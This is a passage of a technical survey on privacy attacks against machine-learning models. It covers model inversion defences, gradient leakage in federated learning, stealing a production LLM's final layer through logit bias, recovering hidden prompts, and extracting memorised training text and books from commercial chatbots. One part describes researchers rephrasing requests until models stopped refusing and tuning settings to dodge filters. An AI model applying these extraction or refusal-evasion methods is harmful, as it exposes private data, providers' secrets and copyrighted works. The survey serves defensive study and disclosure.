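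Negative smoothing can also fail against an attack that was not adapted to it. *CALoR* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on recognisers pretrained on different public data. Smoothing cut an existing attack's success from 85.8% to 29.6% when the recogniser was pretrained on general photographs. When it was pretrained on a large collection of faces, which made it more accurate, success fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. *CALoR* used weaker smoothing than Struppek and colleagues, which may explain part of the failure.

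### Removing the information itself

MID is meant to reduce what the model retains about its inputs, but a classifier needs some of that information to work. *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) showed that making this kind of penalty too strong reduced a face recogniser's accuracy from about 85% to 0.15%. Peng, Liu and colleagues' approach in that paper, BiDO, penalises the link between the picture and the network's internal features while strengthening the link between those features and the correct name. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, an earlier version of BiDO lowered the adapted attack's success on FaceScrub only from 96.9% to 87.6%.

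One training method in those tests did resist the adapted attack. It teaches the recogniser to rely on patterns that people cannot see, which also makes it extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples. The attack succeeded only 5.8% of the time on FaceScrub, both before and after adaptation, and the recogniser was still 94.1% accurate. Smith and colleagues regard the method as an experiment rather than a practical defence.

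Adversarial training has the opposite effect. It teaches a recogniser to use visible features, which are also useful for reconstructing a face. The usual second classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions from one adversarially trained model, while a second classifier that was also adversarially trained recognised 90.1% of them. For reconstructions from the undefended model, the usual classifier recognised 82.3% and the adversarially trained one 46.3%. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as the truth, but their results suggest that one of the best defences against adversarial examples may make faces easier to reconstruct.

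### A narrow layer with a vanishing slope

Yu and colleagues' defence, CALoR, tries to remove information and also deliberately masks gradients. In one recogniser that chooses among 530 names, it compresses 512 internal features into 30 numbers. It then passes those numbers through tanh, which squeezes any value into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but about 0.01 at 3, so the gradient nearly vanishes for values far from zero. CALoR also trains the model to be less confident about private photographs, so an attacker who aims for a score of 1 is seeking a higher score than the model gives those photographs.

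Yu and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a recogniser of high-resolution faces, this time with 50 numbers in the narrow layer.

| Recogniser | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Narrow layer | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Narrow layer and tanh | 96.6% | 64.8% |
| Narrow layer, tanh and lower confidence | 96.8% | 60.8% |

The narrow layer and tanh each lowered the attack's success by about 17 points. When the layer had 500 numbers instead of 50, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time even with tanh, so tanh did almost nothing without strong compression. On a low-resolution recogniser, a layer of 20 numbers cut success from 82.2% to 12.6% without tanh.

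This makes the narrow layer more promising than tanh, but an attacker with the weights can get around both. They can treat tanh as a straight line when calculating the gradient, as BPDA does, or use the features before compression. Yu and colleagues tested only existing attacks, and Smith and colleagues did not include CALoR, so nobody knows how much of its protection would survive an attack designed to get around it.

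### Recovering records from shared gradients

In federated learning, the server sends the current weights to every participant and uses the gradients they return to update the model. Suppose a bank helps to train the lender's model from the section on prediction APIs, with weights of 1.5 and −0.9 and a constant of 0.6. For an applicant with features x, the gradient is

(p − y)·x for the two weights, and p − y for the constant

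where p is the predicted probability of repayment and y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. An applicant with an income of 0.4 and a debt of −0.2 has a p of 0.799. If this applicant defaulted, the bank sends 0.320, −0.160 and 0.799. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and recovers the income and debt exactly. The third number also reveals the default, because it would be negative for anyone who repaid.

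The same division works for one record in any neural network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron and includes constants. For other networks, the server can use gradient matching, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts with a random picture x′ and a guessed label y′, and adjusts them to minimise

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

where g is the gradient the participant sent and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The server knows the weights, so it can calculate the gradient that any guess would produce. If the two gradients match closely, the guess may closely resemble the private picture.

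Participants often compress gradients to save bandwidth, either by rounding them (quantisation) or by sending only the largest values (sparsification), and may also add noise. Earlier experiments suggested that all three made reconstruction harder. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) developed a new reconstruction attack on image classifiers. In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, they argued that this protection may be illusory and that nobody should treat privacy as a by-product of compression.

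The bank's gradient shows how an attacker can adapt to each of these:

- **Sparsification.** If the bank leaves out the smallest number, −0.160, a careless attacker might treat it as zero and conclude that the applicant has average debt. But the server still knows that income is 0.320/0.799 = 0.4 and that p is 0.799, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.38. It can therefore solve 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.9 × debt + 0.6 = 1.38 and recover the debt of −0.2.
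- **Quantisation.** Rounded to one decimal, the gradient becomes 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. Dividing gives an income of 0.375 and a debt of −0.25, which are still close to the true values.
- **Noise.** Random noise can hide more, but training may use the same record in many rounds. If the noise is new each time, the server can look for the one record that best fits all the gradients.

Averaging gradients over a batch of records hinders reconstruction in a different way. If the bank adds a second applicant who repaid, with an income of −0.5 and a debt of 0.3, the average gradient is 0.311, −0.170 and 0.098. Dividing the first two numbers by the third now gives an income of about 3.2 and a debt of about −1.7, both outside the model's scale. The three numbers are not enough to determine the two applicants' four unknown features.

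The gradients of larger networks contain far more numbers. The digit-reading network from the section on exact weights would return 100,480, one for each parameter, while a batch of 100 pictures contains only 78,400 pixels. The number of values therefore doesn't rule out recovering the whole batch, although the search is harder because different sets of pictures can produce similar average gradients. *ARES* (2026) presents a larger-scale attack, based on recovering the network's internal activations, as scalable and practical.

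Differential privacy can limit what any such attack reveals about a record, but the participant must clip the gradient and add the noise before sending it, because a server that adds the noise itself has already received the original gradient.

### Attackers who only send queries

Masking a trained model's gradients can stop a customer from estimating them from its scores, because an overconfident model may return the same score for slightly different pictures. Struppek and colleagues suggested that negative label smoothing might also hinder other attacks that use confidence scores, since it makes those scores less informative. If so, it would work as an output restriction.

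An attacker with only query access can invert a model without estimating its gradients. Peng and colleagues describe Mirror, which uses a genetic algorithm to keep the generated faces with the highest scores and combine them into new ones. Another attack, LOKT, needs only the model's output labels, and Zhuang and colleagues found that defences applied during training did not stop it.

If masking leaves every label unchanged, an attacker who sees only labels receives the same answers as before. Distorting the gradients that participants share during training doesn't protect the finished model either, unless the distortion also limits what the model learns about each record.

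## Recovering a layer of OpenAI's and Google's language models

Commercial language models are too large for the attacks that recover a small network's exact weights. Their last layer is easier to recover than the rest because it only multiplies and adds. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) used ordinary API queries to recover this layer from two OpenAI models for less than $20. The APIs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 also had the features the attack needs, and both companies changed their APIs before the paper came out.

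The last layer starts from a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W·g

The model's width, h, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens. A few thousand numbers therefore determine all 100,000 logits, so the logits can't vary independently.

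### A model with five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. An attacker sees the logits for three prompts but doesn't know the weights or the hidden vectors.

| Token | Secret weights | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| cat | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| dog | −1, 2 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

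The logits for prompt C are twice those for A minus those for B. The logits for any further prompt would also be a mixture of those for A and B, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The attacker concludes that the model's width is 2.

Real answers contain small rounding errors, so the mixtures are never exact. To handle this, the attacker stacks many answers into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the separate directions in which the answers extend. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how far the answers extend that way, and the number of large singular values is the width. For the table, the singular values are 10.3, 7.5 and 0, so the width is 2. If rounding turned the −5 into −4.99, the third value would be about 0.003, and the drop after the second would still be obvious.

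The same answers also reveal the weights, up to a change of coordinates. The columns for A and B can stand in for W. They give "yes" the weights (2, 1) and "no" the weights (1, 3), and in general

recovered matrix = W·G

where G is a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). With many noisy answers, SVD produces a more accurate matrix of the same form. The attacker doesn't know G, but the recovered matrix can still produce every set of logits that W can. Carlini and colleagues proved that queries can never determine W completely, because the earlier layers could absorb a rotation of its coordinates without changing any answer.

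They checked the method on six models with public weights. The measured width was correct or off by one in five of them, including 8,192 for the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but measured 757 because its hidden vectors used only 757 directions at normal precision. After the best change of coordinates, the errors in the recovered matrices were about 30 to 700 times smaller than those of a randomly initialised matrix.

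### Rebuilding logits that the API does not return

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number between −100 and 100, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this setting to encourage or forbid particular words.

Suppose the five-token model's API returns only the top two log probabilities. For prompt B, it returns −0.421 for "dog" and −1.421 for "maybe". To learn about "cat", the attacker adds 10 to its logit, which makes it the most likely token. The API now returns −0.027 for "cat" and −4.027 for "dog". Turning logits into log probabilities subtracts the same number from both, so this number disappears when the attacker takes the difference:

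logit of "dog" − logit of "cat" = −4.027 − (−0.027) + 10 = 6

This is correct because the logits are 5 and −1. Comparing every other token with "dog" in the same way gives the complete list of logits, apart from the common offset.

When an API returns five log probabilities, the attacker can compare four tokens with the reference token in each query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs slightly more than h prompts to recover the matrix. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs to measure only slightly more than h tokens for each prompt.

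The table shows how the number of queries rises as the API returns less.

| What the API returns | Bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | Any size | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log probability | Only −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only, simple search | Any size | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only, best search | Any size | 3.7 | 18.0 |

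Carlini and colleagues thought the restriction in the second row was tighter than any real service would adopt. It still leaks information, because lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 makes the top token very slightly more probable. An attacker can calculate the unlikely token's probability from the size of that increase.

Without log probabilities, the attacker sees only which token the model chooses. For prompt B, the model chooses "dog" until the bias on "cat" exceeds 6. The attacker can find this point by binary search. Biases of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 produce "cat", and 3.125 produces "dog". Ten queries narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1. A faster method biases up to 300 tokens at once, so each reply is one of about 300 tokens and gives up to 8.2 bits of information. It still takes 15 times as many queries as the attack that uses five log probabilities.

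### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that all five measured widths were exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
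| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, leaving out the other three models to protect their weights. After they aligned the recovered matrices with the real weights, the typical error was less than 0.0007. They reported no extraction from a Google model, so the evidence about PaLM-2 shows only that its API offered the features needed for the attack.

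The answers from ada and babbage also showed how these models rescale their hidden vectors. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one direction. When the researchers subtracted the average answer from all the others, the measured width fell by one, as expected with LayerNorm.

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it contains 131 million weights (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000), or about 2% of the total. It can't generate text without the other layers, and the attack can't continue into them because they are not linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The width is more informative because it roughly indicates a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret.

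### What the providers changed and what it cost

A companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes the disclosure. The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

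OpenAI's change stopped the bias from affecting the returned log probabilities. An attacker could still make the five-token model choose "cat" but could no longer read the two numbers that gave the answer in one query. Carlini and colleagues say combining the two features made the attack ten times cheaper, though judging by the query counts above, it was about 15 times cheaper. At the same price per query, recovering the matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost about $80,000 to $120,000 instead of $8,000.

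This restriction left the attack possible, but it worked because few people would pay that much for one layer of a model they can't run. It did less to hide a model's width. By the same calculation, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would still cost only about $8,000 to $12,000.

The change also made it harder for developers to measure the probability of a word outside the top five. A developer using a language model to screen messages might want this measurement for the word "threat", for example. Before March 2024, the developer could bias the model towards "threat" until the word appeared in the list, then correct its probability for the bias. After the change, the developer had to estimate the probability with many queries or do without it. Developers could still use biases and probabilities separately, for example to forbid certain words or to see how confident the model was in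 the words it chose.

Withdrawing logit bias entirely would block all the attacks in the table, but developers would lose a way to control what the model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a list of forbidden tokens instead, which would preserve some of that control. An owner could also disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide, without materially changing its predictions, by adding columns to its final matrix and multiplying them by random noise. Storing LLaMA's weights with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, as many services do to save memory, did not hinder the attack.

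### The logits as a fingerprint

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They focused more on how customers could use it to check what a provider was selling.

In the five-token model, the logits for every prompt obey three rules:

- maybe = yes + no
- cat = 2 × yes − no
- dog = 2 × no − yes

These rules depend only on the last layer, so a customer can use them to identify a model even without knowing the full prompt. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on successive saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models. An answer from one version satisfied that version's rules but not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

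A customer who has worked out the rules can use them to infer what the provider has changed. If the model's answers to the same question change but still fit the rules, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the rules change too, the provider has changed the last layer, most likely by retraining the whole model. The same test could expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own, though slightly retraining the model would evade it.

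An attacker who knows the rules also needs fewer queries to reconstruct later answers. In the example, the logits for "yes" and "no" determine the other three. For a model with a width of 4,096 and an API that returns five biased log probabilities, this cuts the number of queries per complete answer from 25,000 to about 800. One person can pay to work out the rules and publish them, and others can use them until the provider changes the last layer. A higher price per query therefore protects a model less if attackers share the cost.

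Finlayson and colleagues estimated that working out the rules for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $512 with log probabilities and $16,384 with a simple binary search. The second figure is based on eight queries per logit, but the precision they assumed requires about 27, which would raise the cost to about $55,000. At the same prices, Carlini and colleagues' best search would cost about $7,600, with somewhat lower precision.

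They also tried to measure the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. In nearly 6,000 answers collected in February 2024, they found a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted answers would have inflated the measurement. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have many more. Carlini and colleagues had an exact figure but withheld it at OpenAI's request, so their work doesn't show whether the guess was right.

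### Recovering hidden prompts

Companies that build chatbots often put hidden instructions before each customer's message. Morris, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) that a model's probabilities for the next token can reveal text that came before it. This attack reconstructs the model's current input, not its training data.

They first replaced one word in Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the probabilities at later positions. The effect on the most likely tokens faded with distance, but small differences persisted among the unlikely ones. They then trained a separate network to recover text from these probabilities, using about 2.3 million prompts and the probabilities that Llama 2, an open model, gave after each one.

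Their network recovered 27% of new prompts word for word from the basic 7-billion-parameter model and 23% from its chat version. Many of the other guesses had the right subject but the wrong names. For example, a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship became one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". An attacker may therefore learn what a prompt is about but not the names in it.

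Reconstruction was poor until the network received almost the whole list of probabilities. Returning only a short top-k list would therefore have been a good defence against this attack if customers had not been able to use logit bias to obtain the other probabilities.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the low dimension of the logits to reduce the data the attack needs. Slightly more than h log probabilities contain all the information in the hidden vector, so the attacker can ignore the rest of the vocabulary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needs about 4,600 values per generated token instead of 100,277. This makes it practical to measure the probabilities at up to 21 successive tokens, which helps because later parts of a reply often reveal later parts of the prompt.

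The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2's chat version that each method recovered word for word. The text-only method, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced in 2024, uses the model's text output but not its probabilities.

| Prompts | Morris and colleagues | Text only | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
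| Conversations from a safety dataset | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Hiding the probabilities would reduce the risk considerably, especially for code, but the model's replies would still reveal some prompts. Morris and colleagues had written that the "only foolproof way" to protect prompts was to return only text and always choose the most likely token. Their own binary search still works under these conditions if customers can bias tokens. The text-only results suggest that prompts would not be completely safe even if the provider blocked this search.

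The hidden instructions that chatbot companies write are much harder to recover than the prompts in the table. Nazir and colleagues scored how much the tokens in the recovered prompts overlapped with those in the real ones, where 100 means the two sets are identical. Their method scored 88.9 on general instructions but only 50.7 and 43.7 on two collections of chatbot instructions, even after further training on 50 examples from each. They think the chatbot scores are lower because chat models learn during training not to repeat such instructions.

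Attacking a closed model this way would also require billions of queries. The network that reconstructs prompts works badly on models it was not trained on. When Nazir and colleagues moved theirs from Llama 2 to Mistral, another open model, its overlap score on general instructions was 37.7, compared with 61.0 for the text-only method. An attacker would therefore need training examples from the target itself. With 2 million prompts, 16 tokens per reply and 4,600 log probabilities per token, collecting them would take about 37 billion queries, even if each query revealed four new log probabilities. The researchers avoided this because they could run Llama 2 on their own computers.

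OpenAI's change in 2024 would multiply this number by about 15, so generated text is the more realistic source for an attacker. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) recovers prompts from text alone but assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. Some models from Qwen and DeepSeek meet this condition, because their developers publish the weights and also run public services. An attacker can then study the model in private and use the service only to collect replies based on the hidden prompt.

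### What OpenAI's API offers in 2026

OpenAI's documentation in 2026 still lists the same logit bias range and an option to return log probabilities, now for up to 20 likely tokens at each position. But according to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for these settings, support can differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models", so a new model may not return any log probabilities.

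The slower search remains possible in principle where customers can bias tokens and make the model consistently choose the most likely one. A list of 20 scores can also reveal information about an input even if the customer biases no tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a predictor trained on as few as 100 examples could use the top 20 logits to predict, better than chance, attributes of an input that the user had not asked about. Predicting an attribute slightly better than chance reveals far less than recovering a prompt, but it requires only the scores that such an API returns in normal use.

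## Extracting training text from chatbots

A language model can leak its training data through the text it writes, even if the service returns no probabilities. This happens when the model has memorised a passage, meaning its weights encode the passage closely enough that the model gives those words a very high probability.

Suppose someone types the first line of an email that appeared many times in a model's training data. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the next 50 tokens about 60% of the time, because 0.99^50 is 0.605. If it had not memorised the email and gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, the chance would be less than one in a million billion.

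In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of memorised passage. A passage is discoverable if the model produces it when prompted with the words that came before it in the training data. It is extractable if an attacker who has never seen the training data can find some prompt that produces it.

### Generating text and ranking it

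The first large demonstration was on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave it short pieces of web text, let it continue, and looked for memorised passages in the results. To find them, they used membership inference. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes one of their measures as a ratio of perplexities. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable:

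perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave each token. Repetitive text also has a low perplexity, so the attackers divided this number by a similar measure from zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. A line of "ha ha ha" is predictable to both the model and zlib. A memorised phone number is predictable only to the model, so its ratio is much lower.

Hiding the probabilities stops the attacker from ranking outputs this way, but the phone number still appears in the output, and the attacker can search the web for it instead. Carlini and colleagues searched Google by hand and confirmed about 600 memorised passages, or roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data.

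Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in a model's output. They chose 50 because, apart from direct quotations, news articles written after a large training dataset was collected never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with it. In a billion tokens of GPT-2's output, they found about 166,000 different 50-token sequences from the dataset. The number found in 2021 was therefore small mostly because checking was slow.

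### ChatGPT's training data for $200

Nasr and colleagues then attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, which returned no token probabilities. With ordinary prompts it seemed unusually private, as only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to copied 50-token sequences, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" describes a prompt that made ChatGPT stop replying like a chatbot and produce text resembling web pages. With this prompt, ChatGPT reproduced training text at about 150 times its usual rate. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

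The automatic check missed many passages. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, only 70 of which were in their dataset. If that sample was typical, about 30% of the outputs were memorised, so an attacker who couldn't rank them would still have many memorised passages to find.

The researchers also took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT the beginning of each one. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly only 3.5% of the time, while the instruct model did so 75% of the time. Chat training had made the memorised text harder to reach without removing it, much as gradient masking hides adversarial examples. A provider that tested ChatGPT only with ordinary prompts would have found little of this text.

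The attack didn't work on any other commercial model the researchers tried. They reported it to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

### Whole books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for much longer texts. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, using only the text each model returned. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised them heavily, so the sample does not represent books in general.

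The researchers gave each model a few words from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many altered versions of the request until they complied. They also adjusted each model's settings to avoid triggering filters.

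They measured success by near-verbatim recall:

recall = (words in long matching passages) / (words in the book)

A passage counts only if it contains at least 100 matching words in the right order, with only small gaps. For example, suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, and then reproduces another 70. The measure joins the two runs and counts 130 words. If the model also reproduces 80 words from a later scene, those don't count because the passage is too short. The recall is 13%, although the model copied 210 words exactly.

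The table shows results for six of the books.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 3.9% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | – | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | – | 0.1% | 0.0% |

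These numbers come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives slightly higher figures for *Harry Potter*: 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

The differences between models don't show which one memorised most, because each figure comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue, always stopping by the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at every chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text, which shows that the model had memorised more than the simpler attack revealed.

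The *Harry Potter* run cost about $120 on Claude, $8.16 on Grok and $2.44 on Gemini. Shops sell the novel for much less than $120, but its price doesn't indicate how much an attacker would pay for private text that isn't for sale.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025. When they tried again that December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

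### Memorised or copied from the prompt

A chatbot can also reproduce a passage because the user supplied it in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that capable models repeat passages in the prompt at essentially the same rate whether or not those passages were in their training data. Researchers who tested only training passages would therefore mistake copying for memorisation. To avoid this, they need to run the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen in training.

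To guard against copying, Ahmed and colleagues supplied only part of a book's opening in their main experiments. The model generated everything after that, including the earlier replies it was continuing. As a second safeguard, they tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. Every model failed to continue the novel's opening.

The control group was only one new novel, but Gemini's longest near-verbatim passage from *Harry Potter* was 9,070 words, too long to have been copied from a short prompt or produced by chance. The 100-word minimum also excludes text that only resembles a book. For example, GPT-4.1 retold a scene from *A Game of Thrones* with the same characters and events but different wording, and the researchers did not count it as extraction.

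### What extraction rates measure

An extraction rate gives a lower limit on how much a model has memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed one doesn't rule it out. The paper also cites some earlier estimates that put the memorised share of training sequences between 0.1% and 10%.

The range is wide partly because results depend on the prompts. Nasr and colleagues compared discoverable and extractable passages in GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data.

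| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Even after generating several hundred billion tokens, the attack found only 36% of the discoverable passages, meaning those the model completes when given the preceding text. It also found 618 passages that the model had failed to complete that way, so neither test finds every memorized passage.

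Generating more output also exposes more memorised text. A billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B contained about 590,000 different memorised sequences, and 500 times as much output contained over 30 million. A short test can rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model, at first produced more memorised sequences than GPT-Neo, but it began to repeat itself sooner, so GPT-Neo produced more in the end.

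The share of output that is memorised can also mislead because it counts repeated text. If a model repeated one licence agreement a million times, the share would be high, but the model would have revealed only one document. Averages over the whole training set can understate the problem, because they can hide complete copies of particular works. For example, Claude reproduced almost all of *1984* but hardly any of *Catch-22*.

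Attackers can usually extract more when they have the weights. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. They used beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and compares their probabilities before choosing one. Ahmed and colleagues could not use beam search through the commercial APIs. Withholding probabilities and control over how the model picks its words therefore removes a useful tool, though the results for Claude show that attackers can sometimes succeed without it.

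Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models, which may give attackers another way to extract training text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning enabled models to reproduce up to 60% of copyrighted books left out of the fine-tuning data.

### Filters that block exact copies

A provider can compare each answer with the training data and block any long match. A filter that blocks every run of 50 tokens found in the training data would stop a chatbot from reciting a chapter exactly. But if the chatbot changed every fiftieth token, the longest matching run would be 49 tokens, and the answer would pass even though it was 98% identical to the chapter.

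Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text. Attackers could still extract memorised information by asking for small changes in style. Sometimes the original prompts worked unchanged, because the model produced an altered copy that the filter did not block.

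A stricter filter would catch more of these copies but also block more harmless answers. At a limit of 20 tokens, it could block ordinary sentences, since Nasr and colleagues found coincidental matches of up to 25 tokens. It would also block well-known quotations and standard legal wording. It could still miss a name and phone number, which may take up fewer than 20 tokens.

If an attacker asks the chatbot to repeat a private letter and the filter visibly blocks the answer, the attacker learns that the letter was probably in the training data. Like rounding scores, filtering offers no protection if someone obtains the weights.

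Exact-copy filters prevent a chatbot from accidentally giving long quotations to ordinary users, who have no reason to try to get round them. They are much weaker against someone trying to extract the text.

### Removing duplicates before training

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data, so it changes what the model learns. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that models yield more memorised text when they are larger or when their training data contains more repetition. If deduplication prevents a model from memorising a passage, nobody can extract it, either through prompts or from the weights.

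In practice, deduplication may leave many repetitions behind. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythia, each trained with and without deduplication.

| Model | Output tokens in memorised sequences | Estimated minimum number of memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 6.76 million |
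| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 6.76 million |

Deduplication reduced the estimated number of memorised sequences by 5% in the smaller model and hardly at all in the larger one. Both deduplicated models produced memorised text more often, which the researchers could not explain. They attributed the small benefit to coarse deduplication. For example, removing only duplicate documents would keep 500 different emails that end with the same signature, so the model would still train on that signature 500 times.

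Finer deduplication could remove the extra signatures, but developers often train on the same data several times, which repeats every passage. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained for more passes over their data leaked more, and they suspected extra passes were one reason for ChatGPT's high leakage rate.

A provider can add a filter to an existing chatbot in response to a complaint, whereas deduplication requires retraining the model. Even after deduplication, a model may still memorise a passage it has seen only once, and only differential privacy limits memorisation for every record.

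### When a model counts as anonymous

Extractability also has legal consequences, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to uses of a model that involve no personal data. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB addressed extractability in its reply, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

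According to the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking into account the available technology and the cost of any further information needed. The opinion cites the ChatGPT attack in a footnote. A $200 attack that returns names with contact details seems clearly to be one of those means, though the opinion leaves decisions about particular models to national authorities.

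Because the test applies to each person, a low average extraction rate is not enough to pass it. Aerni and colleagues raised the same objection to using averages in membership inference.

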